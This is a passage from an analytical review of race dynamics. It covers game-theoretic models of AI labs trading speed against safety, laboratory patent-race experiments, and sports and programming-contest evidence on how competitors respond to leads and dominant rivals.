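If enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A leader that is 0.4 ahead has a 20% chance, and one that is at least 0.5 ahead takes no risk. Risk is highest when the teams are level, as effort is in the tug-of-war.

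A team that knows only its own capability can't respond to the gap. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take risks. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
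|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Learning about a rival raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second. In both rows, the risk is lowest when labs know nothing about any lab's capability, including their own, but a lab can hardly avoid learning something about its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so the side with the higher score has better odds but can still lose. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes winning much more likely. If capabilities are public, the race is still most dangerous when the two sides are level. But in a less decisive race, cutting corners improves a side's odds less, so even level rivals are more careful. In one of their examples, making capabilities public raises the risk only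 if a side whose score is 0.2 higher wins at least 77% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US quickly built up its own arsenal. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a country can race to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead. But it mostly concerns how fast the US built missiles rather than which precautions it skipped, so it is weak evidence about safety.

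In the basic version of the model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI labs are probably closer to this case, since many of them release powerful models.

### When the follower gambles

A close race isn't always the most dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that learn about a technology over time. Each can deploy it early, at some risk of disaster, or wait until it understands the technology better. New knowledge arrives at random, at a rate neither country can change, but how readily each deploys a risky version can vary with the gap between them.

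Suppose a disaster lowers both sides' payoffs by 1 and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which again measures enmity. A follower that would otherwise certainly lose can deploy a system that has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Deploying it changes the follower's expected loss from e to 0.2 + 0.5e, so the follower is better off deploying if e is above 0.4. If the follower is so far behind that the chance of winning is only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, it is better off deploying only if e is above 0.8.

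The full model has a similar pattern. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles, and catching up reduces the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore predicts that the most dangerous gap may be a moderate one, where the follower is unlikely to win by careful work but could still win by cutting corners. Liu's followers take risks for much the same reason, but endanger nobody else.

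Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, countries always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both hold back while one is ahead, and they deploy only a safer version if they draw level. A small safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

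*The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When leading is very valuable, whether the two sides can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

### Whether a leader can afford to slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let development speed depend on the gap. Each of two firms can develop at any speed from zero to a set maximum, and can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' maximum. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits.

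Development has no direct cost in the model, so a follower has no reason to give up. In the equilibrium that allows restraint, the follower always goes at full speed, while the leader either keeps racing or slows down until the follower catches up. If the leader slows down, both firms then advance together at the speed of safety.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and r the interest rate. Suppose that the leader has just reached the limit of what is safe, and that the risk of disaster beyond it is a constant λ per unit of time. For each dollar of current profit, racing forever is worth

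1/(r − α + β + λ).

If the leader instead slows to the speed of safety, the follower takes T = G/(1 − g) to close a gap of G. Slowing down is then worth

(1 − e^(−kT))/k + e^(−kT)/(r − g(α − β)), with k = r + β − gα.

The first term is the leader's profit while the follower catches up, and the second is the leader's profit once they are level. A larger lead takes longer to give up, and the leader's profit grows more slowly during that time than it will afterwards. The larger the gap, therefore, the less attractive it is for the leader to slow down.

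The next table applies the model's formulas to one set of values (r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5). The units are arbitrary, so the pattern matters more than the numbers.

| Risk of disaster (λ) | Largest lead at which the leader slows down | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress at which level firms can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
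| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1 | Any | Any |

Even where the table shows that restraint is possible, the firms may not achieve it, because at every risk from 0.5 to 1 there is also an equilibrium in which both race forever. At a risk of 0.9, a leader that is 0.1 ahead would lose only 1.5% of its value by slowing down if its rival kept racing after catching up, but that is enough to keep the leader racing.

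A large gap has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader with a long lead can take precautions because it will still finish first. Here, the race has no finish, and a leader that slows down eventually loses its whole lead. Which model is closer to the truth for AI labs depends on whether a lab can do its safety work without letting a rival catch up.

The last column of the table shows why unreleased models matter. If a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, the rival can speed up in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. A longer delay makes this more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

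In the earlier model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in which firms' work is hidden, a delay keeps the follower from quitting. In this model, a delay makes it harder for level firms to hold back. Secrecy leads to more racing in both models.

### How far the frontier goes

The other AI models can't show how effort responds to a gap. In *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each chooses only when to stop for good. The danger disappears once both have stopped, unlike in their other model.

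A firm wants to continue developing the technology as long as the percentage increase in its profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3% but carry a 2% risk of ending them, continuing is worthwhile. As the technology advances, the risk eventually outweighs the gain.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point, leaving the firm effectively a monopolist. The last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as this monopolist, because in the model a stronger rival doesn't lower the percentage gain from further progress.

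The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level. Continuing looks most attractive under this assumption, because a rival that also advances takes some of the profit. At the upper limit, either firm can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

In one of the paper's examples, firms share a growing market. If their shares don't depend on technology, the two limits coincide at a technology level of 1.0. If each unit of lead multiplies the leader's share relative to its rival's by 2.7, the limits are 1.9 and 3.5. The rate of disaster at the upper limit is 0.8 per unit of time, compared with 0.3 when shares are fixed. Stronger rivalry can therefore push the frontier to a much more dangerous level, but the race still ends.

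Slow news can. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and during that time the rival's work keeps the danger alive. If this takes long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. With a constant risk λ and the same meanings of α, β and r as before, this happens when the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

In the paper's numerical example, the threshold is 15 units of time, although a disaster would arrive after one unit on average. If the firms were five times as impatient, the threshold would be three units. With values like these, delay alone doesn't seem very likely to cause endless racing. When news travels fast, each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, but the frontier passes the upper limit only by an amount comparable to the average delay.

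Doubts about whether a rival is willing to stop can do more damage. Suppose some firms would never stop, whatever their rivals did. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, the firms always race until disaster if each thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above 17%, racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium. Faster news has a mixed effect, because it also encourages a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

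### Publication and the number of labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan allows more than two labs, but each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on research throughout the race. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's value.

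In the calibration, three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their combined value, they finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance. These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then set the importance of a head start so that racing labs would spend an assumed 50% of their computing power on research. The 69 months follow from these and other assumptions.

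A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger over the race by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is now the monthly interest rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 8.25%. Under the common rule, the threshold is only 0.25%, because delaying every lab equally doesn't change who wins and the rule counts the danger to all of them.

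If every lab published all its findings immediately, the labs would choose the slower pace without a rule requiring it. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would make every lab's system more dangerous, including its own. Similarly, in step-by-step growth models with very fast imitation, firms do little research because any lead disappears immediately.

But in those models, a little imitation often speeds up progress by keeping firms level. The labs in Gan's model can't respond to being level, so the model leaves out this effect. Partial or delayed publication might therefore speed up a real race. Gan warns that delays, private research and foreign rivals would weaken the result.

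In Gan's model, adding labs makes the race faster and more dangerous. With two labs, the race takes 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, it takes 15 months and the chance is 81%. Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among firms, which choose how much to put into speed and how much into safety. With more firms, a larger part of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each would expect to lose from building the technology.

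Neither model includes a gap, but more competitors would probably also make gaps smaller. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose capabilities are publicly known and range from 0 to 2, and enmity is 1. Increasing the number of teams from two to five then halves the average gap between the best two, from 0.67 to 0.33, and raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

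## Laboratory experiments on races

In a laboratory, researchers can set the conditions that are hardest to observe in a real race, such as the gap between competitors, the prize and how much each side knows. Most experiments pair people at computers and let them spend money on the next step. Players keep their winnings minus what they spent, so they have a reason to give up when the odds turn against them.

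### How quickly followers give up

Kassab and Xie (2025) based the experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* on the model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in which a follower two or more steps behind quits. In Montreal, 94 people each played ten races against changing opponents. The first player to reach 16 steps won 20 units, worth C$5, and players who finished together split the prize. In each round, a player could do nothing, buy one step for 0.2 units or buy two for 0.8, and chance did not affect progress. If both players bought at least one step, each got another free, which represented what firms learn from each other's research.

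In equilibrium, level players buy two steps per round, and a leader slows to one once the follower has quit. As predicted, level players bought the most steps per round, about 1.7, compared with 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. But followers gave up much more slowly than the equilibrium predicts, and leaders with short leads often continued at full speed.

| Gap | Follower bought nothing | Follower bought two steps | Leader bought two steps |
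|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| Three steps | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| Four steps | 53% | 31% | 51% |
| Predicted at all three gaps | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At gaps of five or more, followers bought nothing 94% of the time, and leaders slowed to one step 72% of the time. So followers got discouraged, but only after falling further behind than the theory predicts.

Players who started behind rarely gained by persisting, because those who started ahead won or shared about 95% of their races. A player who started behind could therefore expect roughly 1 unit of prize money, little more than the cost of a single round at full speed.

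Kassab and Xie also compared each pair's combined earnings with the most it could have earned. If one player starts two steps ahead, the follower should quit at once and the pair should waste no money. In the longer races, such pairs lost 20% of their possible earnings, not much less than the 27% lost by pairs who started level.

Players moved closer to the theory with practice. The difference in effort between followers and level players was larger in the second half of each session than in the first, so inexperience probably explains some of the followers' early persistence.

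Followers keep competing even in contests where, in theory, they should give up. In one experiment in Mago and Sheremeta's *Multi-battle contests* (2016), the first player to win two battles took the prize. In the theory they tested, the higher bid wins each battle. Drawing level is then worth nothing, as in Konrad and Kovenock's tug-of-war, so the loser of the first battle should stop bidding.

Players bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted afterwards. Contests that should always have ended after two battles often went to a third. A third battle happens only if the player who lost the first wins the second, so followers must often have outbid leaders.

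*The tug-of-war in the laboratory* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2018) found the same pattern when a player needed a lead of a given size to win. Players bid too little on the first step, where they were level, and too much on later ones. Bids also tended to rise the longer a contest went on, although in theory only the gap matters. Effort therefore didn't collapse after the first step the way it does in Konrad and Kovenock's model.

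Deck and Sheremeta also tried a smaller prize, greater impatience and a larger lead needed to win, each of which should have lowered bids by the same amount. These changes are interchangeable in Konrad and Kovenock's model because the loser of the first step quits. Suppose the prize is 100 and money loses 10% of its value with each step a player waits for it. If a two-step lead wins, the winner of the first step collects the prize one step later, so winning that step is worth 90. Requiring a three-step lead lowers this to 81, and so does cutting the prize to 90.

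In the laboratory, requiring a larger lead reduced bidding the most. That makes sense if players don't expect their rivals to quit, because a longer contest then means paying for more steps and waiting longer.

### Races with luck

*Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader should outspend the follower and the follower should almost stop competing once far behind. Two players raced to complete ten steps, and chance helped decide who took each one.

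In Zizzo's experiment, contrary to the model, leaders outspent only followers who were far behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level spent more when they were nearer the end, as the model predicts. But investment rose with progress in general, for reasons the model doesn't explain, so even this result may not support it.

Followers in Zizzo's experiment had more reason to persist than those in Montreal, because luck could let them catch up even if the leader kept spending. In the Montreal races, a follower could never gain on a leader who went at full speed. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the theoretical result that followers are less discouraged when a race is more random.

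In a race to ten steps, players may speed up because they can see the end. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo removed the finishing line and had players compete for a series of prizes over an indefinite period, with luck affecting progress. They found that investment was highest when rivals were close, but in most versions of the game one player still ended up with a lasting lead. An earlier account of the experiment, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that this happened in three of the four versions and that players invested too much on average.

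Players responded to small changes in the rules far less than the theory predicts. If managers behave similarly, a model that predicts a sharp switch from rivalry to dominance may be right about the direction of the change but wrong about how sudden it is.

### Changing what it is worth to be level

None of these experiments varied the profit that players earn while level, which determines the strength of both the escape-competition effect and the Schumpeterian effect. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) mainly varied that profit in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. Players could pay for research that gave them a chance of moving their technology up one step, and they earned profits according to their position. The experimenters represented tougher competition by paying level players less.

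This is a cleaner test than one based on company data. In a real industry, innovation also affects competition, because a firm that invents something may escape its rivals or drive them out. Here, the experimenters set the profit, so differences in research spending couldn't have caused it.

Tougher competition made level players invest significantly more, which is the escape-competition effect. Players who were behind invested less, as the Schumpeterian effect predicts.

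Aghion and colleagues ran one experiment that could continue indefinitely and one with a fixed end, and compared longer and shorter time horizons. The fall in followers' investment was particularly clear when the horizon was short. The same is true in the simple step-by-step model, because a price war leaves a follower with only the chance to take the lead later, which is worth little if the game will probably end soon.

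A chance that the game will end works like a higher interest rate, because it makes later profits count for less. The next table shows what happens in the simple model when Δ, the toughness of competition, rises from 0.5 to 1. (A leader earns 1 and the imitation rate is 0.1, as in the earlier examples.)

| Interest rate | Level firm's effort | Follower's effort | Share of time the firms are level |
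|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Rises by 46% | Falls by 24% | Falls from 30% to 19% |
| 1 | Rises by 79% | Falls by 63% | Falls from 37% to 14% |

The last column shows the composition effect. Aghion and colleagues also found this effect in the laboratory, where a smaller fraction of pairs were level under tougher competition.

All three findings agree with the step-by-step models. They compare players in the same position under different degrees of competition, so they don't show whether leaders outspend followers or whether followers quit. They also don't show whether tougher competition speeds up progress overall.

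The experiment suggests that a price war among AI labs would push close rivals to work faster and lead those behind to try less hard. A trailing lab whose investors want a quick return would probably cut its efforts most, because it couldn't count on the profits from a later lead.

### Choosing between speed and safety

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players chose how much risk to take rather than how much to spend. The researchers recruited people online, paired them and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

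Each round also paid a small amount. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 units each if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The winner could lose everything in a setback, and the chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Even in the most dangerous version, where the maximum risk was 90%, the prize was so large that the best reply to a safe rival was to take a little risk. Two players who always chose safe over nine rounds would earn 59 units each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would finish half a step ahead and be due 110.4 units, with a 10% risk of losing them, so expected earnings would be about 99 units.

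After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. But Fernández Domingos and Han ran the versions at different times, and added the 10% version after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may not be due to risk alone.

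A rival's last move was more strongly associated with a player's behaviour. For a player who would choose unsafe half the time after a round in which both players chose safe, the share would be about 65% if the rival had chosen unsafe instead. A half-step lead could decide the race, so players had good reason to match a rival who gained one.

The effect of falling behind was smaller and depended on what had just happened. After two safe choices, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to 57%, in the version of the analysis where this effect was statistically significant. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect for all situations, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices, though not reliably.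 Because players get ahead by making unsafe choices, it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it.

The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than the evidence. The experiment also provides little evidence about shared disasters like those in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a setback harmed only the winner.

### Why players spend too much and stay too long

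Players commonly overspend in laboratory contests of all kinds, often spending more than the prize is worth. The overspending usually persists even after plenty of practice.

Players who lose the first battle may keep bidding partly because they enjoy winning. Suppose the prize in Mago and Sheremeta's contest is 100 and winning any battle is worth an extra 20 in satisfaction. The loser of the first battle then has 20 to gain from winning the second, instead of nothing, and will sometimes bid. But in equilibrium that player would win the second battle only one time in twelve. First-battle bids would also rise by a fifth, whereas real players bid less than predicted in that battle. Mago and Sheremeta therefore combine a taste for winning with limited reasoning, in which players consider features of a strategy one at a time instead of working backwards from the end of the contest.

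Mistakes provide another explanation. Breitmoser and colleagues found that a quantal response equilibrium fitted their results much better than the standard equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but not always, and everyone allows for everyone else's errors. Followers often continue when they would lose only a little by doing so, but less often the more they would lose, so they give up gradually as the gap grows, as they did in Montreal. Leaders can't count on them to quit, so it makes sense to keep spending.

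The limits on what players can choose also affect which mistakes they can make. A player who should spend nothing can err only by spending too much. In Montreal, level players should have bought the maximum of two steps, so they could err only by buying too few. Random mistakes alone would therefore make the peak in effort at the level state lower than it should be, even if followers were not especially determined.

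Bids may rise during a long tug-of-war partly because of selection. Contests between people who give up easily end early, so the ones that last contain a larger share of stubborn players. Average bids could then rise even if nobody changed their behaviour. Players may also find it harder to quit after spending a lot, as might a company that has already paid for several generations of a technology.

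### What players can tell us about companies

Small prizes make some of these motives look more important than they would be in business. If a player values beating a stranger at an extra C$1, that is a fifth of the prize in the Montreal experiment, but it would be negligible next to the profits of a leading AI company. An executive may care about winning far more than a laboratory player does, but we still can't use the experiments to estimate how much a company would overspend.

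It is easier to test whether business people behave differently from students. In *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider ran an internet experiment with more than 6,400 people, including 267 consultants from an international firm, and found that the consultants behaved much like everyone else. The experiment was about trading rather than races, and the consultants made decisions for themselves, without colleagues or a budget. Still, it gives some reason to think the choice of subjects matters less than the choice of game.

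The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from the laboratory to companies. If level players in an experiment invest more when their profit is lowered, companies could well do the same, even if their response is much larger or smaller. The finding that followers persist is harder to apply. The Montreal players quit more readily with practice, so managers who have run many races might not persist, but no AI lab has had much practice at this particular race.

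Companies also fund research differently from players in an experiment, who pay for each try out of the money from the experiment. A trailing AI lab may have to persuade investors to fund its next model, and they could give up before its managers do. A lab funded by a rich parent company, however, could keep going long after a player with C$5 at stake would have stopped.

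## Tournament data on the effect of a dominant rival

Tournaments and online contests have more at stake than C$5, and many competitors have years of experience. But researchers can't choose the conditions, and they usually see only a result, such as a golfer's score, rather than the effort behind it. A player who does worse against a strong rival may have tried less, taken a gamble that failed or made mistakes under pressure. Race models predict the reduced effort and sometimes the gamble, but not the mistakes.

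### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Tiger Woods won far more often than any other male golfer in the early 2000s. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown asked whether other golfers played worse in the tournaments he entered. Raw scores aren't enough to tell, because Woods chose his tournaments and may have favoured harder courses. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the study and found that golfers in the world's top 20 took 6.0 more strokes over a tournament when Woods was playing. When they adjusted for other differences between tournaments, the gap was less than a fifth as large.

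Brown compared each golfer's scores on a course in years when Woods played there with the same golfer's scores in years when he didn't. This removes lasting differences in course difficulty and player skill. She also adjusted for the weather, the prize money, the television audience and the strength of the other entrants. After these adjustments, top-20 golfers took 0.6 more strokes in the first round when Woods played, which is less than 1% of a typical round of about 70 strokes. For lower-ranked golfers the effect was about 0.2 strokes, which could easily be chance.

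The effect grew during Woods's winning streaks and disappeared during his slumps, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, reprinted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*. If the courses had been harder in the years he played, his rivals would have scored worse whatever his form. Crowds and cameras presumably followed him through the slumps too, so they are unlikely to be the main cause.

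In 2014, Connolly and Rendleman objected that Brown had left out some tournaments and overstated the precision of her estimates. Golfers in the same tournament face the same grass and the same hole positions, so when one scores badly, others probably do too. A hundred bad scores in one week are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred bad scores in different weeks. The table shows how much this matters for top-20 golfers. (The ranges follow from the published standard errors.)

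| Scores | Source | Extra strokes when Woods played | 95% range, ignoring shared conditions | 95% range, allowing for shared conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Brown | 0.60 | 0.05 to 1.15 | Not given |
| First round | Babington and colleagues, more tournaments | 0.68 | 0.16 to 1.20 | −0.01 to 1.37 |
| Whole tournament | Brown | 1.36 | −0.07 to 2.78 | Not given |
| Whole tournament | Babington and colleagues, more tournaments | 1.09 | −0.20 to 2.39 | −0.92 to 3.11 |

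Babington and colleagues conclude that there is little robust evidence of a superstar effect, but their first-round results are stronger than this conclusion suggests. In the sample closest to Brown's, they estimate an effect of 0.87 strokes, which remains statistically significant after they allow for shared conditions. With more tournaments, the effect narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual threshold. Over a whole tournament, the data are compatible with both no effect and an effect of three strokes. Whole-tournament scores also leave out golfers eliminated halfway, who may include the players Woods affected most.

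Brown estimated that Woods would have earned $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million between 1999 and 2006 if his rivals had played as well as usual, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011). The same doubt applies to this estimate, since prizes depend on the whole tournament.

Babington and colleagues also looked for the effect in women's golf and alpine skiing and found nothing consistent among highly ranked athletes, but their tests were too imprecise to provide much evidence. When Annika Sörenstam, the dominant woman golfer of the time, entered a tournament, her top rivals' first-round scores rose by an estimated 0.12 strokes. The 95% range was −0.7 to 1.0, which includes Brown's estimate of 0.6. In women's downhill skiing, the estimated effect of the champion Lindsey Vonn had a margin of error of about seven seconds either way, in races that last about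 100 seconds.

### Teams that are slightly behind

Brown's result suggests that a much stronger rival discourages people. Berger and Pope (2011) argued in *Can Losing Lead to Winning?* that being slightly behind motivates people. People dislike falling short of a goal, and a rival's score may serve as one. A team just behind at half-time would then try harder than a team just ahead, much as action–reaction predicts.

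Berger and Pope analysed more than 60,000 professional and college basketball games in the United States. In the professional league, the NBA, they estimated that being slightly behind at half-time raised a team's chance of winning by 5.8 to 8.0 percentage points relative to what the half-time score would predict. Each point of lead at half-time normally raises the chance of winning by about four percentage points, so a team one point ahead should win about eight percentage points more often than a team one point behind. In their data, that advantage was missing. In *More on the question of whether it’s better to be one point behind at halftime* (2009), the statistician Andrew Gelman urged them to make clear that they were comparing results with a model.

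Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2020), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, repeated the analysis with other years and other sports.

| Sample | Matches | Effect of being slightly behind, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, 1993–2009 (Berger and Pope's period) | 17,535 | 8.3 | 1.6 to 15.0 |
| NBA, other years | 17,001 | 0.9 | −5.6 to 7.4 |
| College basketball, 1999–2009 (Berger and Pope's data) | 40,216 | 2.1 | −2.4 to 6.7 |
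| College basketball, 2009–2020 | 53,751 | −0.1 | −4.3 to 4.0 |
| Australian football | 21,567 | −2.3 | −7.0 to 2.5 |
| American football | 17,614 | −0.1 | −9.3 to 9.1 |
| Rugby | 13,085 | 3.6 | −4.2 to 11.4 |
| All matches outside Berger and Pope's samples | 127,517 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

The last row also includes women's professional basketball. If the true effect were 5.8 percentage points, the new matches together would have had a 99.6% chance of revealing it. Klein Teeselink and colleagues think the original finding was most likely a coincidence.

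This is good evidence that merely being behind doesn't make professionals try harder, but it doesn't show how they respond to large gaps. A one-point deficit at half-time barely changes the odds of winning, so race models in which luck matters a lot predict almost no change in effort. Klein Teeselink and colleagues cite studies of tennis and political campaigns in which falling well behind led to further losses.

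Berger and Pope also ran laboratory contests in which people pressed buttons as fast as they could. People told halfway through that they were slightly behind then worked harder than those told they were far behind, tied or slightly ahead. These players learned the score only once, whereas a basketball team sees every basket and can respond immediately. AI labs fall in between, because they learn how good a rival's model is mainly when it is released.

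### Programmers with much stronger rivals

TopCoder, which runs contests to obtain software for its clients, also holds regular competitions in which programmers have 75 minutes to solve three problems. It randomly assigns entrants to virtual rooms of up to 20, and each room is a separate contest. The number and skill of a programmer's rivals are therefore random, which makes these competitions a cleaner test than golf.

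Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2012), in *Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments*, used results from more than 4,000 programmers in 181 events. They predicted a range of scores for each entrant from past results. Superstars were entrants whose ranges lay entirely above those of everyone else in the room, and there were 1.3 per room on average. Each additional superstar lowered the other entrants' scores by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 2.6 points for each additional ordinary rival.

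Programmers between roughly the 83rd and 94th percentiles of skill reacted most, losing about 20 points for each extra superstar. Ordinary entrants above them seemed to score higher when there were more superstars, but there were too few of these entrants for a precise estimate.

The number of rivals matters in a similar way. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 programmers in 755 of these rooms, all with cash prizes. When a room had more entrants, the least skilled did about as well, most of the others did worse, and roughly the top 5% did better. In the theory they tested, a strong entrant can make the extra effort needed to stay ahead of more rivals, while an average one makes less effort because winning has become less likely.

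A model fitted to the data predicts that enlarging a room from 14 to 25 entrants would lower the average score by 41 points and raise the top score by 386. The actual rooms held 15 to 20 people, so the exact numbers are uncertain. If AI labs responded like this, a new competitor would speed up the leader and slow down most of the others, widening the gap between them.

Familiar rivals have a different effect from superior ones. *When Rivalry Backfires* covers 16,846 programmers in software contests and finds that, on average, they did better when they happened by chance to compete against people they had a history of rivalry with. More skilled programmers benefited more.

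### Less effort, more risk or more mistakes?

The programming contests also recorded what competitors did, which helps distinguish between the three explanations. Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues focused on the hardest problem, where skilled programmers lost most of their points. The next table describes the group just below the top.

| Explanation | Expected sign | What happened as superstars were added |
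|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Fewer people attempt the problem, or they spend less time on it | No fewer attempts and no less time |
| More risk | People submit sooner, because a quick answer earns more points if it is right | No sooner |
| Worse performance under pressure | People make more errors in the same amount of time | About 5% more wrong answers per superstar |

The evidence suggests that pressure caused the increase in errors, but time at the keyboard is an incomplete measure of effort. A programmer who has lost hope of winning may keep working but concentrate less, which would also produce more errors.

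The evidence on whether Woods intimidated other golfers conflicts. Intimidation should have hurt his playing partners most, and *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods and Does Phil Mickelson Really Choke?* (2008) found that they scored 0.46 strokes a round worse than normal between 1998 and 2001. But Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo used the tour's near-random grouping of golfers and found no such effect. Their test is probably fairer, because golfers who reach a late group with Woods by playing unusually well would tend to do worse in the next round anyway. Brown also found no evidence of riskier play. Reduced effort is therefore the most likely explanation, though nobody observed it directly.

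Skiing offers a better measure of risk, because skiers who take too much risk often crash or miss a gate. In the men's downhill, Babington and colleagues found that skiers outside the top 50 were 8 percentage points more likely to finish when the champion Hermann Maier raced. They may also have been slower, but that estimate is unreliable. The higher finishing rate suggests that they skied more cautiously, whereas models such as Liu's predict that followers will gamble. These skiers had little chance of winning even without Maier in the race, so the result may not apply to a competitor who could still catch up by having a lucky run.

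### From tournaments to AI labs

Woods's rivals started every tournament level with him but already scored worse in the first round, so they were apparently reacting to his ability rather than to a lead. The closest parallel in AI is a lab with more computing power or better researchers than the rest, regardless of which lab currently has the best model. In Konrad and Kovenock's tug-of-war model, a weaker firm makes no effort in most positions. The golfers reacted less drastically, although their effort may have fallen more than their scores suggest, because a professional who prepares less still plays well.

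Golfers also have prize money to play for if Woods wins. The winner of a tournament on the main American tour gets 18% of the prize money, the runner-up gets 10.8%, and about half the field gets something. In theory, when one entrant is almost certain to win, the others compete for second prize as if the favourite weren't there. For an AI lab, the value of second place depends on how good its model is, what its rivals charge and how fast the market grows, so it isn't fixed in advance as it is in golf.

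Competitors may value a high place for more than the prize money. TopCoder usually paid only the top two in a room, but Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti estimated from how people competed that finishing tenth was worth 37% as much as winning. Programmers use their results to impress employers, among other things. Similarly, a lab with little hope of leading might keep spending to stay close to the frontier because that helps it attract staff and investors.

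A lab has more reason to persist than a golfer does, because a lab that eases off starts the next step further behind, while golfers start level each week. A lab can also copy its rivals during the race, whereas TopCoder's entrants see each other's solutions only afterwards. But unlike a golfer, a lab can run out of money partway through.

The finding about programmers' mistakes is harder to apply to a company, where people have months to work and can check one another's results. If pressure has a similar effect in a lab, a strong rival could make the lab's systems less safe even if nobody decides to cut corners. The AI race models leave out this possibility because they treat risk as something a lab chooses.

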